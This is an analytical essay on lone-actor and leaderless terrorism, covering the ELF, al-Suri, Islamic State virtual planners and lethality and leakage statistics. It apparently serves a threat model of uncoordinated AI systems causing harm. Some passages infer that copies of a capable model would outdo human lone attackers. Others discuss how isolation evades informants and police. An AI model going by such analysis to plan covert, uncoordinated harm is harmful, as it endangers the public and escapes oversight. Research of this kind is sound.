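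Small numbers make this harder to settle. Only 39% of the incidents were isolated, and the rest belonged to sprees or longer series by the same people. Eight vehicle fires at one Californian dealership in 2004 formed a single spree. Chermak and colleagues suggest that incidents may rise when particular cells are active and fall when those cells are caught. Incidents would also fall if a cell's members got jobs or fell out with each other. The drop in 2006 was abrupt, so fear of informants probably explains part of it, but the annual totals are not enough to determine how much.

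### The Turtle Island Liberation Front

Ferguson became an informant years after the fires. In a more recent case, the FBI had an informant before any attack took place. On 12 December 2025, agents arrested four people in the Mojave Desert, where they had allegedly gone to test bombs for New Year's Eve attacks on companies in southern California. The Justice Department's *Four Defendants Arrested for Alleged Anti-Capitalist and Anti-Government Plot* says the agents made the arrests before the group had completed a working device.

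The four allegedly belonged to the Turtle Island Liberation Front, an anti-capitalist group with a public Instagram page. According to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Charges Four Members of Anti-Government Group with Terrorism Felonies* (2025), one of them wrote the plan and recruited the others, and they used an encrypted chat for a more radical faction. If convicted, two defendants face up to 25 years in prison and the other two face up to life. Newsday reported in January 2026 that three had pleaded not guilty and the fourth had not yet entered a plea.

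Encryption did not protect the group from people it had let in. The Intercept's *Longtime Paid FBI Informant Was Instrumental in Terror Case* (2025) found from court papers that a paid informant and an undercover agent were involved in nearly every stage. The informant allegedly received the written plan at a meeting with its author on 26 November. The undercover agent joined on 7 December, and five days later the agent and the informant drove the defendants to the desert. The plan allegedly allowed for more targets "if enough comrades" could be found. A group that needs more people has to trust strangers, and the ELF's advice to start a new cell was meant to avoid that. Someone who wants no help can also avoid it, although lone attackers often tell other people what they intend to do.

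The case is weaker evidence about infiltration than it first appears. The Intercept found little sign that the Front existed beyond a small online presence and a few attempts at community events. It is unclear how the FBI first identified the group or how long the informant had known its members before the plot emerged. Brad Crowder, an activist convicted in an earlier case that relied on an informant, raised the possibility that the informant had suggested the plot, though nothing published establishes this. If the FBI's own people helped advance the plot, the arrests are weaker evidence of how easily the FBI could find a cell that was already determined to attack.

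## Al-Suri's call for individual jihad and the attacks that followed

Jihadists, militants who fight to impose Islamic rule, have used both directed and inspired attacks, so the two methods can be compared within one movement. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 from Afghanistan. It and its later rival, the Islamic State, also urged sympathisers abroad to attack without joining any organisation. Abu Musab al-Suri, a Syrian whose real name is Mustafa Setmariam Nasar, made one of the fullest arguments for inspired attacks.

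### "System, not organisation"

Al-Suri took part in an Islamist uprising that the Syrian government crushed in 1982, and he later trained recruits in Afghanistan. According to Terrorism Monitor's *Al-Suri’s Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training*, he concluded that the *tanzim*, the kind of secret hierarchy he had once belonged to, was vulnerable because the capture of one member endangered everybody else, which is much the same weakness Beam saw in the pyramid. States were also cooperating more closely against terrorism after the Cold War and closing the havens where such groups had sheltered.

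Al-Suri was already teaching an alternative to centrally led cells before the September 11 attacks. Cruickshank and Hage Ali (2007), in *Abu Musab Al Suri*, reviewed more than 20 hours of video from lectures he gave at an Afghan camp in the summer of 2000. He drew al-Qaeda's structure to show his students how easily the police could round up cells that all led back to one leader. He advised them to form separate groups of no more than ten instead.

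Al-Suri expected isolation to help recruitment as well as secrecy. He said that hierarchies had failed to attract young Muslims, who feared that a mistake would lead the authorities to them, and that others wanted to take part without joining an organisation. Joosse claimed that isolation also brought the ELF more people.

Al-Suri's slogan for the remedy was *nizam, la tanzim*, "system, not organisation". Anyone could adopt the system, alone or with a few trusted associates. Leaders would offer only general guidance and have no direct ties to the attackers, and nobody would command operations above the level of a small cell. He set this out in a 1,600-page book that appeared online around the end of 2004. He intended a common aim, a common doctrine and a programme of self-education to hold the movement together.

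This is close to Beam's phantom cells, but al-Suri did not assume that recruits would share an outlook. Many of the tens of thousands who trained in Afghanistan had gone home with no intention of fighting. He complained that recruits "come to us with empty heads and leave us with empty heads", and insisted that ideological teaching come before weapons training. He also wanted open warfare from permanent bases wherever possible, but it rarely was, so he recommended individual attacks to most people.

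### How far the organisations followed him

Cruickshank and Hage Ali call al-Suri the principal architect of al-Qaeda's structure after 2001. The American invasion of Afghanistan destroyed al-Qaeda's camps, and small, locally recruited groups then carried out attacks in Bali, Casablanca, Istanbul, Madrid and London. They concede that these attacks do not perfectly fit al-Suri's model, since the Madrid bombers had ties to experienced jihadists and the London bombers travelled to Pakistan, where al-Qaeda filmed their leader.

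They have no proof that any of the attackers had read al-Suri. Al-Qaeda had just lost its camps and many of its leaders, so it would probably have had to disperse regardless of what he wrote. They reply that some of his former students became recruiters and that his works circulated widely online. This is reasonable evidence that he had readers, but weaker evidence that he changed what al-Qaeda did.

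Hudson Institute's *How Al-Qaeda Works* uses captured documents and insiders' accounts to argue almost the opposite. It says al-Qaeda's leaders thought a leaderless jihad could not work and instead followed the principle of "centralization of decision and decentralization of execution". Osama bin Laden approved proposals and provided money, then left the planning to deputies. One of the men behind the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa said nobody had specifically told him that the mission was bin Laden's. Outsiders could easily mistake this arrangement for a lack of control. But al-Qaeda's own papers are weak evidence about people outside it, because they would probably not mention a stranger who attacked after reading a website.

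*A Man, A Plan, So What?* (Etches, 2019) compares al-Suri's book with the conduct of al-Qaeda in Iraq, the insurgent group from which the Islamic State grew. The group matched his advice on only four of ten measures. Al-Suri wanted few links between commanders, but the group built strong ones. It also went against his advice by coercing the local population and trying to hold cities early in its campaign. Etches cites a claim by Islamic State writers that the group's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, knew al-Suri's ideas but did not embrace them.

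Because al-Qaeda in Iraq was fighting a war on the ground, the comparison tests al-Suri's advice on insurgency more than his call for individual attacks abroad. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) find in *ISIL's Virtual Planners* that the Islamic State embraced his call to attack with whatever means were available. It also ran a hierarchical division for foreign operations, with commanders for different regions. Both organisations thus encouraged inspired attacks while keeping the kind of structure al-Suri had wanted to replace.

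### Sageman against Hoffman

In his 2008 book *Leaderless Jihad*, the psychiatrist and former CIA officer Marc Sageman argued that the threat had passed from al-Qaeda's commanders to "a multitude of informal local groups". These "bunches of guys", as he called them, were typically friends who radicalised together and planned attacks without outside direction. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, criticised the book in his review "The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism". He thought al-Qaeda had rebuilt itself in Pakistan's border areas and was again directing operations against the West.

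Sageman replied that Hoffman had misrepresented him, because he had called the new groups the main threat but not the only one, and had recommended capturing or eliminating al-Qaeda's core. Hoffman answered that evidence kept emerging of direction by al-Qaeda's leaders, both in the London bombings of July 2005 and in a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, which the authorities foiled in August 2006.

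They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sageman relied on trial transcripts from eight countries and complained that Hoffman cited intelligence summaries and congressional testimony. Hoffman pointed out that Sageman had published short biographies of the people in his previous study but not the new one, so readers could not check the data. Both complaints seem fair. A trial may not uncover a defendant's contacts in Pakistan, and readers cannot check the secret intelligence an official cites. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?*, separately questioned Sageman's claim that the internet was transforming how terrorists interact.

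Part of the disagreement between Sageman and Hoffman comes from treating a plot as either local or directed. Cruickshank and Hage Ali describe the London bombers as a cell that formed on its own and then sought al-Qaeda's help. If they are right, Sageman's account fits how the group began, and Hoffman's fits how it became capable of the attack.

### Forty-seven attacks

Classifying attackers is difficult because almost all of them know other extremists. *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism* (Mullins, 2017) proposes four levels. Attackers at the first level are more or less isolated and only inspired by an ideology. Those at the second have extremist contacts but plan for themselves. Those at the third coordinate with a wider network, and those at the fourth have an organisation's training, money and logistical support. Mehdi Nemmouche, who killed four people at the Jewish Museum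 in Brussels in 2014, attacked alone but belongs at the fourth level because the Islamic State had trained him and he acted for it. Yassin Salhi, who murdered his employer in France in 2015, had a friend in Syria but seems to have planned the killing himself.

In 2016, Mullins counted 47 attacks with at least some jihadist motive in Western Europe, North America and Australia between January 2012 and 12 June 2016. About 70% of the attackers acted alone and another 19% in pairs. He could confirm links to a foreign terrorist organisation in seven cases, which killed an average of 26.4 people each, while the others killed an average of one.

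These averages leave out the last attack on Mullins's list. On 12 June 2016, Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, and Mullins did not yet know whether an organisation had helped Mateen. Mullins calculated the averages for both possibilities, and in 2017 he described Mateen as a lone actor. The first three rows below give Mullins's figures, and the last two follow from his list of attacks.

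| How the attacks are counted | Deaths per linked attack | Deaths per other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Orlando left out | 26.4 | 1 |
| Orlando counted as linked | 29.3 | 1 |
| Orlando counted as autonomous | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Orlando autonomous, Paris left out | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Orlando autonomous, Paris and Brussels left out | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The Paris attacks of November 2015 killed 130 of the 185 people who died in the seven linked attacks, and the Brussels bombings of March 2016 killed another 32. Two linked attacks killed nobody. A single nightclub shooting more than doubles the average death toll for the autonomous attackers, and 24 of their other 39 attacks killed nobody. The ratio between the two groups is therefore about 26 to 1 in the first row but less than 4 to 1 in the fourth.

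Leaving out Paris shows that seven cases are far too few for a stable average. Including it is not an error, though, because the ability to mount an occasional attack on that scale may be the main thing an organisation adds.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. In January 2015, two brothers with links to al-Qaeda attacked the offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, and an associate who cooperated with them killed five people in separate attacks. Mullins counts the brothers as linked but not the associate. Eleven of the 47 cases, all of them counted as autonomous attacks, are borderline, often because mental illness obscured the motive. Without those eleven and Orlando, that average would be 1.4.

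These figures support Sageman on the number of attacks and Hoffman on the number of deaths. If Mateen acted by himself, autonomous attackers carried out 85% of the attacks, while the seven linked cases caused two thirds of the deaths. This is only an indirect test of what either man wrote in 2008, since the Islamic State and its admirers later carried out much of the violence.

Mullins's count also omits foiled plots, which probably makes organisations look more effective than they were. He cites research by Petter Nesser and colleagues which found that most recent plots in Europe had connections to the Islamic State and that the authorities had thwarted most of those. An average over completed attacks includes the Paris attacks but excludes the organisation's failed plots, which would lower the average. The count leaves out failed plots by lone attackers too, but they seem to fail less often.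 Vision of Humanity reports that, across all ideologies, lone attackers are three times as likely as groups to carry out their plans.

If the same factor applied to Mullins's cases, the gap of 11 to 1 in the table's third row would shrink to about 3.7 to 1 per attempted plot, or 1.3 to 1 without Paris. The gap per person would be even smaller, because the Paris attackers were a team and most of the others acted alone. The expected harm from a lone attacker and from a member of an organisation may therefore differ much less than the averages of 26.4 and 1 do.

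### Attackers guided from a distance

The Islamic State also developed a method between directing attacks and inspiring them. HSToday defines a remotely planned attack as one in which Islamic State operatives guide the attackers through sustained online contact, without training them or having any other physical connection to them. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) interprets this method as a response to pressure, including tighter security on the Turkish border, that had made it harder to send trained fighters home to the West.

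According to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, the group assigned its planners to countries whose languages they spoke. These planners recruited attackers, encouraged those who hesitated and helped to choose targets and timing. In 2016, Rachid Kassim was in touch from abroad with several women in France who had never met. When one of them lost interest in the attack he had proposed, he put her in contact with two others who were planning a different one. The police arrested the women after that attack failed.

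Nesser and colleagues studied 38 plots in Europe between 2014 and October 2016 that had links to the Islamic State, and found reports of online guidance from members in 19 of them. Counting only travel and training as links would therefore misclassify many guided attackers as autonomous.

The planners gave the Islamic State some control over people it had never met, without exposing its own operatives to arrest. But the attackers lost some of the protection of isolation. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman judge that guided cells run a greater risk of interception, even with encryption. A recruit also cannot easily tell who else is in the conversation. One American with a remote coach believed he belonged to a cell of four, but the other three were FBI informants.

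Guidance does not seem to have made attackers more destructive. Mullins found that remotely guided attacks up to March 2017 killed slightly fewer people on average than attacks by lone actors and autonomous groups. The 2018 study also judged guided attacks in Europe and the United States less successful than those by returning fighters. The simplest explanation is that instructions are a poor substitute for training, which Mullins thinks has to happen face to face. But the planners may have attracted especially inexperienced people, and interception may have stopped their more ambitious plots.

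If that explanation is right, organised jihadist attacks are deadly more because of training, money and logistics than because of command. The comparison might then understate what isolated AIs could do, because copies of a capable model have the same skills from the start, without training. This is an inference from the human cases, and it does not apply to tasks that need several actors at once.

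The Islamic State still uses the method. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) describes how the group's Afghan-based branch guides attackers through messaging platforms. *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province* (DIIS, 2025) finds that reports of foiled plots in Europe with Islamic State connections multiplied from late 2022 through 2024.

### The figures for 2024 to 2026

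Most recent attacks are nonetheless at the inspired end of the range. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026) attributes most attacks and plots in 2025, across all ideologies, to lone actors or small cells acting on their own initiative. ASIS International's table of Europol's figures lists 24 jihadist attacks that year. Attackers completed nine, killing five people and injuring 81, and the authorities foiled the other 15.

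World Border Congress's *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* repeats Europol's conclusion that terrorists no longer need large organisations to cause harm. That is true, but the nine completed attacks killed an average of fewer than one person each, below even Mullins's lower figure for autonomous attackers.

Acting alone did not keep most of these people safe from the police either. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* reports that lone actors were responsible for 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks in 2024, and that attackers completed only six of the 24. So at least 14 of the 20 lone attempts (70%) failed or the authorities discovered them in time. The true share may be lower, because nobody can count people who planned an attack and gave up unnoticed.

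The youngest plotters are especially easy to catch. Vision of Humanity reports that authorities intercepted 97% of plots involving minors between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of those involving only adults. These figures again cover all ideologies.

The Danube Institute's *Europe's Jihadi Migrants* (2026) covers a longer period, classifying 100 jihadist plots in Europe that involved migrants between May 2015 and May 2025. Self-starters inspired by the Islamic State accounted for 79% and operatives who had travelled from the Middle East for 9%. The institute is a conservative think tank with an interest in migration, and its sample leaves out more than half of all plots. But unlike Mullins's count, it includes plots that never became attacks, and inspired plotters still far outnumber directed ones.

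ISD's *Islamic State group activity in the US in 2025* (2026) counts two successful attacks by Islamic State supporters in the United States in 2025. Religion Watch's *Jihadist terrorism taking familiar shape, but academic researchers remain blindsided* (2026) reports that al-Qaeda, the Islamic State's rival, renewed its call for attacks in the West in 2026, as more videos urged Muslims there to act alone.

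Some of these attackers seem to take their timing from each other. START InSight's (2026) database of jihadist attacks in Europe records 15 incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. It classes an attack as emulative if another attack in the preceding days inspired it. Its percentages imply that about ten of the 18 incidents in 2021 were emulative, three of 18 in 2022 and seven of 12 in 2023. Beam had expected isolated militants to follow the example of others, and in some years more than half did. But these imitators could not choose the moment in advance, and the drop from ten to three in a single year suggests that no organisation could have relied on them to follow.

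## How much harm lone attackers do

Most lone attackers strike once, and then the police arrest or kill them. Few have lasted as long as Theodore Kaczynski or killed as many people as Anders Breivik. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who hated industrial society, sent or planted bombs in the United States from 1978 to 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. Breivik, a Norwegian right-wing extremist, killed 77 people on one day in July 2011, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 in a shooting on the island of Utøya.

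### Kaczynski and Breivik

Kaczynski lived alone in a cabin in Montana and had no accomplices, so the FBI had no informant like Jacob Ferguson who could record him. But he also had no help, and his campaign progressed slowly. The Cato Institute's list of political killings in the United States dates his first murder to December 1985, seven years after his first bomb. His other two murders came in December 1994 and April 1995.

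Kaczynski also had no spokesman because he worked alone, so he wrote his own manifesto, whereas the ELF had press officers to explain its fires. The Washington Post printed the manifesto in 1995 after he promised to stop the bombings if a newspaper published it. His younger brother recognised the ideas and the style and turned him in, according to Middle East Forum's *Flaws in the ‘Lone Wolf’ Analysis*.

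*Lone-Actor Terrorism – A Systematic Literature Review* (Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, 2021), which covers 109 studies, describes a similar problem that the criminologist Paul Gill calls the "lone-actor terrorist dilemma". An attacker who tells nobody anything beforehand may look insane rather than political, but anything he does say can give him away.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism in Europe* (Craciunas and Muro, 2025) describes how Breivik tried to fit into several far-right groups and online circles and failed each time. He then founded his own organisation, the "Knights Templar", and was its only member. He claimed to have thought about his plot for almost a decade, and spent at least a year directly planning it.

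Anders Breivik had no accomplice who could betray him while he prepared his 2011 attacks in Norway. But he also had no organisation to carry out further attacks, so his campaign ended when he was arrested that same day. Others could only imitate him, as the Christchurch attacker said he had done when he killed 51 people in 2019.

### Deaths per attack

Much of the research on lone attackers relies on data collected by the sociologist Ramón Spaaij. Spaaij (2010), in *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism*, found 72 cases in 15 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, between 1968 and May 2007, and put their share of all terrorist incidents at 1.28%. This is probably too low, because he counted each attacker's whole campaign as one case, even Kaczynski's, which lasted 17 years, but divided by the number of individual incidents. Spaaij's later book counts attacks instead. Gartenstein-Ross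 (2014), in *What Does the Recent Spate of Lone Wolf Terrorist Attacks Mean?*, gives the book's totals as 88 people and 198 attacks between 1968 and 2010, about 1.8% of all incidents.

Those lone attacks killed an average of 0.62 people each, while terrorist attacks of all kinds in the same countries killed an average of 1.6. The gap depends heavily on which attacks count as lone. Spaaij leaves out Oklahoma City because Terry Nichols helped McVeigh prepare, and his data end the year before Breivik's attacks. The first row below gives Spaaij's average, which implies about 123 deaths. The other rows add Oklahoma City and Breivik's bombing and shooting, which are counted as one attack.

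| Lone attacks counted | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaaij's data | 198 | 123 | 0.62 |
| With Breivik | 199 | 200 | 1.00 |
| With Oklahoma City | 199 | 291 | 1.46 |
| With both | 200 | 368 | 1.84 |

The decision about how to treat one accomplice more than doubles the average number of deaths per lone attack, and with both attacks included, lone attackers kill more people per attack than terrorists in general. The general figure of 1.6 is not very reliable either. If 198 attacks were 1.8% of the total, there were about 11,000 attacks, and September 11, if the data include it, would account for roughly a sixth of the deaths.

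Deaths per attack is also a poor measure of how much harm each person does. The average of 1.6 is 2.6 times the average for loners, so three people who carry out one such attack together kill fewer people, on average, than three loners attacking separately. But many organisations attack repeatedly for years, and deaths per attack doesn't reflect how many attacks their members carry out.

### Why American loners look deadlier

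Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, combined Spaaij's data on lone attacks with a database of group attacks, covering the same 15 countries from 1970 to 2010. In a summary for Good Authority (2016), he writes that the average group attack killed almost one person and the typical lone attack about half as many. Groups remained deadlier in most countries after he accounted for other explanations, but in the United States loners were deadlier.

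Phillips attributes the exception to strong American counterterrorism. The authorities monitor phone calls and internet traffic, and the FBI can follow an organisation across state lines, whereas no European police force can do the same across national borders. Both measures hurt organisations more than they hurt lone attackers, who have no accomplices to communicate with.

This explains why the United States has few attacks by groups, but it explains why those attacks kill fewer people only if the police are especially good at stopping the deadliest plots. They may well be, since larger plots take more preparation. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 476 American incidents in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as loners did.

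Another possibility is that many American groups were not trying to kill anyone. The recorded ELF and ALF arsons and bombings caused no deaths. If many of these appear in the data as group attacks, they would lower the American average for groups regardless of what the FBI did. Guns are a weaker explanation because American groups can buy the same ones as loners, though Phillips suggests that easier access to powerful weapons might be why American loners kill more people than loners elsewhere.

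A study of Afghanistan from 1997 to 2013, summarised in the 2021 review, found that lone attacks were about as lethal as group attacks, though it found very few lone attacks. This fits poorly with his theory. If strong policing is what makes loners comparatively deadly, group attacks should have been far deadlier than lone ones in a country with such a weak state.

In *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, Turner, Chermak and Freilich studied 230 fatal attacks from a database of American extremist crime. Including only fatal attacks avoids the problem of attackers who did not mean to kill. For every death caused by a loner, members of formal or informal groups caused just over 0.6, and people acting together without a clear group caused 0.4. When the researchers included injuries, these figures fell to roughly 0.3 and just over 0.2. Loners' attacks remained more severe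 when the researchers excluded September 11, Oklahoma City or both, but most of the differences in deaths were marginal.

These ratios come from a statistical model that holds constant the weapon, the number of attackers and several other factors. Without those adjustments, groups would surely look far deadlier in the full sample, which includes September 11. Adjusting for the number of attackers is reasonable when comparing a loner with a similar person who belongs to a group, but it removes some of the advantage of organisation, because extra attackers are a large part of what a group provides. The sample also excludes every attack in which nobody died, so it cannot show whether lone attackers or groups are more likely to fail.

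### Who completes the plan

Studies disagree even more about failure. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024), who also wrote the 2021 review, compared lone actors, pairs and members of groups in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*. Their sample was 143 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales and sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Jacques (2024) reports in *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* that 30% of the 44 lone actors had completed their plan, against 40% of the 20 people in pairs and 41% of the 79 in groups.

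By contrast, the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that lone attackers in the West are three times as likely as groups to carry out their attacks. The same advantage narrowed the gap between Mullins's averages.

The British gap may be chance. About 13 of 44 loners completed attacks, against 32 of 79 group members. With samples that small, the loners' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percentage points above the groups' to 28 points below it. Kenyon and colleagues also counted people, not plots, so five friends who complete one attack together and go to prison count as five successes. A few large plots can therefore raise the groups' figure considerably. The sample includes only convicts, so it leaves out attackers who died, including some of the most successful of both kinds.

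A count of plots has a different weakness, because it includes only the failures that come to light. Groups that give up may leave messages and witnesses, but loners who give up usually go uncounted, which makes loners look more successful than they are. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, cite evidence that lone plots are carried out more often because they are simple, but Schuurman's 2018 study cites evidence that loners complete fewer of their attacks.

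The choice of completion rate can determine whether lone or group plots look more dangerous. With the British rates and Spaaij's averages, a group plot would kill about 3.5 times as many people on average as a lone one. If loners are three times as likely as groups to succeed, a lone plot would kill slightly more. These calculations mix countries and periods, so neither result is a real estimate.

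All these comparisons also fail to separate the effects of acting alone from the traits of people who end up alone. Jacques reports that 57% of the British lone actors had a mental illness, a personality disorder or some form of neurodivergence, compared with 10% of those in groups. Schuurman and Carthy, who compared 45 lone attackers with 58 from groups, suggest that poor social skills and isolation may keep some people out of groups. Loners might therefore do less harm partly because groups rejected the less capable people. The same selection may not apply to AI systems that have no contact with each other, so a low average for human loners is weak evidence that such systems would be less capable. This is an inference from the human data, and none of these studies tests it.

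### Leakage

Lone attackers have no accomplices to inform on them, but many disclose their intentions to other people before the attack, which researchers call leakage. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks in *Bombing Alone*. In 79% of cases, someone else knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. Almost 60% had shared specific information about their research, planning or preparation, according to the 2021 review.

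The 2018 study by Schuurman and colleagues examined 55 lone attackers in more detail, using 198 variables for each. The main results were:

| What the attackers did or experienced before the attack | Share of 55 cases |
|---|---|
| Told others of their extremist convictions | 86% |
| Gave others the idea that they were involved in something suspicious and potentially violent | 58% |
| Expressed a wish to commit an unspecified attack | about 33% |
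| Disclosed a specific intention | 26% |
| Took any measures to keep the plot secret | 26% |
| Were under official suspicion of terrorism while preparing | 27% |

Many of them began leaking months or years before the attack. Most kept their weapons at home, often in plain sight.

This study does not independently confirm the earlier one, because most of its cases come from Gill's dataset. The researchers also chose the cases with the most information about preparation. That probably exaggerates leakage, since a person who told his friends and argued with strangers online leaves more evidence than one who said nothing.

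Other samples give different rates. In 120 European cases covered by the 2021 review, 46% of attackers leaked something. About a third of those revealed only their ideology, so roughly 30% of the sample disclosed an intention to act. An American study in the same review found leakage in 84% of cases before September 11 and 76% afterwards. Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of leakage. If it includes expressing beliefs, a man who rants about the government has leaked even if he never mentions a plot that someone could report.

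Turner and colleagues observe that informants and intercepted messages are of little use against somebody without accomplices, but that many loners leak their plans to relatives, friends or strangers. Police therefore depend more on tips from the public, but the people who hear about a plot may not realise what they have heard, or may not want to report a brother or a son.

The greater difficulty is that many harmless people show similar signs. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone attackers with a sample of the general public and found that about 23% of the public knew someone with an extremist ideology. In a country with 50 million adults, more than 11 million would know someone they could report. In a 2019 paper, Schuurman and colleagues counted only 125 cases of lone-actor extremism in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015.

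In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied a standard list of warning signs to the gunman who attacked the Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. They found 72% of the signs present, including four that suggest a high or imminent risk. However, they already knew the outcome and could assemble evidence that no single acquaintance or police officer had at the time. They also traced the attack's influence on later ones through the language of Terrorgram and of other lone attackers.

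### How alone lone attackers are

Schuurman and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that truly lone attackers are rare "anomalies" and that researchers should perhaps drop the lone wolf category. John Horgan, who worked with Gill on the 119 cases, similarly told the National Institute of Justice that the image of a man living by himself in the woods is "an old characterization". The Middle East Forum's article goes further and lists only Kaczynski and Breivik as real lone wolves.

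There is good evidence that many lone attackers have social ties to other extremists. In the 2018 study, 62% of the attackers had been in contact with people who were clearly radical, extremist or terrorist, 31% had belonged to or taken part in such a group, and 29% had help with preparation. Some loners had first tried to form a cell. Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, seems to have continued alone only after he failed to recruit anyone.

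"Anomalies" is still too strong a word for a trait that may apply to more than a quarter of the sample. The researchers found no contacts for 29% of people and had no information about contacts for another 9%. They also report that 78% had outside encouragement or justification for violence, but this includes material that people only read or watched. Louis Beam expected his followers to read the same newspapers, so this kind of influence is compatible with leaderless resistance.

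Whether anyone could direct the attackers matters more for the doctrine, and the 2018 study found outside pressure or guidance to attack in only two of the 55 cases. Nobody commanded most of these people, so they were alone in the sense Beam cared about. But they did not get the security he promised, because many had friends, former comrades or helpers who knew enough to be suspicious.

Schuurman and colleagues also find a link between secrecy and lethality, and name Breivik and Kaczynski as attackers who took care to stay hidden. If the link is strong, tips from the public would mainly stop the attackers who would have done the least harm. The evidence is mixed, though. Kaczynski was extremely secretive but killed only three people. Nidal Hasan killed 13 at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009 after exchanging emails with a radical cleric, and Spaaij reports that officials had judged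 those emails harmless.

### Why the average misleads

A few attacks cause most of the deaths, so the same few names keep coming up. The Cato Institute counts 208 people who killed somebody in a politically motivated attack in the United States between 1975 and 2025. More than half of them killed one person, but the mean is 17 because September 11 and Oklahoma City caused 88% of the 3,577 deaths. The other 186 attackers killed 430 people, an average of 2.3 each.

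When harm is this uneven, a study's average depends largely on whether it happens to include one of the rare large attacks. Suppose one lone attack in 200 kills 80 people and the rest kill 0.62 on average, as in Spaaij's data. The true average is then about 1.0. But a sample of 198 attacks has a 37% chance (0.995^198) of containing no such attack, and its average would then be near 0.62. Nothing in the sample would reveal the error, even if the data covered four decades and 15 countries.

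Gartenstein-Ross suggests that Spaaij's data may be more useful without Breivik, because he is such an outlier. The Cato Institute likewise sets aside the two largest American attacks to see trends in the others. Excluding outliers makes sense for describing a typical lone attack, but it is a poor way to estimate total harm, because the excluded attacks caused most of it.

In 2014, Gartenstein-Ross called Breivik's attack the deadliest lone attack in history and wrote that the next deadliest attacker had killed 18 people over several attacks. Less than two years later, a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86. Craciunas and Muro include both attacks in their sample of 56 lone attacks, failed attacks and foiled plots in Europe between 2001 and 2021, and note that most attacks kill few people or nobody.

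In *Preventing Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2011), Bakker and de Graaf call lone attacks "black swan" events that are almost impossible to categorise. Past averages are an especially poor guide to attacks larger than any so far. According to the 2021 review, 60 experts in one study were split on whether a lone attacker using weapons of mass destruction would kill 100,000 people in a single attack before 2050.

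Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. In Spaaij's table of case studies, Yigal Amir is at the bottom of the scale, with one person killed and none injured. He killed Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, who was trying to make peace with the Palestinians. A loner can therefore have a large political effect without killing many people, though he has little control over what the effect will be. The Cato Institute recognises that death counts are an incomplete measure of the harm from assassinations, but knows of no consistent way to weight some deaths more than others.

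### The figures for 2025

According to the Institute for Economics and Peace, lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the past five years. Their share of deaths may be quite different.

The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports 57 deaths from terrorism in Western countries in 2025, 280% more than the year before. Two attacks caused about half of them. In January, a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, and in December, two gunmen killed 15 at a Jewish gathering on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Because the Bondi attack involved two gunmen, it was not a lone attack under a strict definition.

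This large percentage increase is weak evidence about the long-term trend, because it starts from only 15 deaths in 2024. In the United States, 28 people died in 2025, the most since 2019. But the Cato Institute finds no statistically significant rise in the frequency of deadly political attacks there since 1975.

Organisations still cause most terrorism deaths worldwide. The Institute for Economics and Peace attributes 3,869 of the 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, or about 70%, to four of them, including the Islamic State and its affiliates. Only 1% of deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. This broadly fits Phillips's argument that loners matter most where the state makes organising difficult. But the figures don't test that argument well, because organisations in war zones can also hold territory and recruit openly, so they would probably kill more people than loners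 there even if the police were better.

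## Shining Path and the Provisional IRA: movements with leaders to capture or bargain with

The organisations behind most terrorism deaths have leaders whom a state can capture or negotiate with, while a leaderless movement does not. In 1992, Peruvian police captured the leader of Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. In 1998, the British and Irish governments reached an agreement with the political wing of the Provisional IRA, which had fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland.

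### The capture of Abimael Guzmán

Abimael Guzmán, a philosophy professor, founded Shining Path and began its war against the Peruvian state in 1980. *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)* (Freeman, 2014) describes how the group grew from a few hundred members to between 10,000 and 20,000 militants. The conflict killed nearly 70,000 people, and Counter Extremism Project's *Peru* attributes more than half of those deaths to Shining Path. In July 1992, the group set off a car bomb that injured hundreds of people in a wealthy district of Lima. *Chronology of Events* lists the attack among the most damaging in a series of bombings over several months.

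Police captured Guzmán on 12 September 1992, along with several senior lieutenants and a computer that held information on 23,430 members. According to Freeman, they arrested 200 members within days, more than 1,000 within weeks and 7,000 within two years. They caught 12 of the 19 central committee members in only about three months. From prison, Guzmán called for peace, and more than 3,000 members surrendered.

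In the raid, the police captured Guzmán and also learned from his computer who his followers were. If he had escaped but left the computer behind, they could still have made many of the same arrests. Losing a leader therefore probably does less damage by itself than this case suggests.

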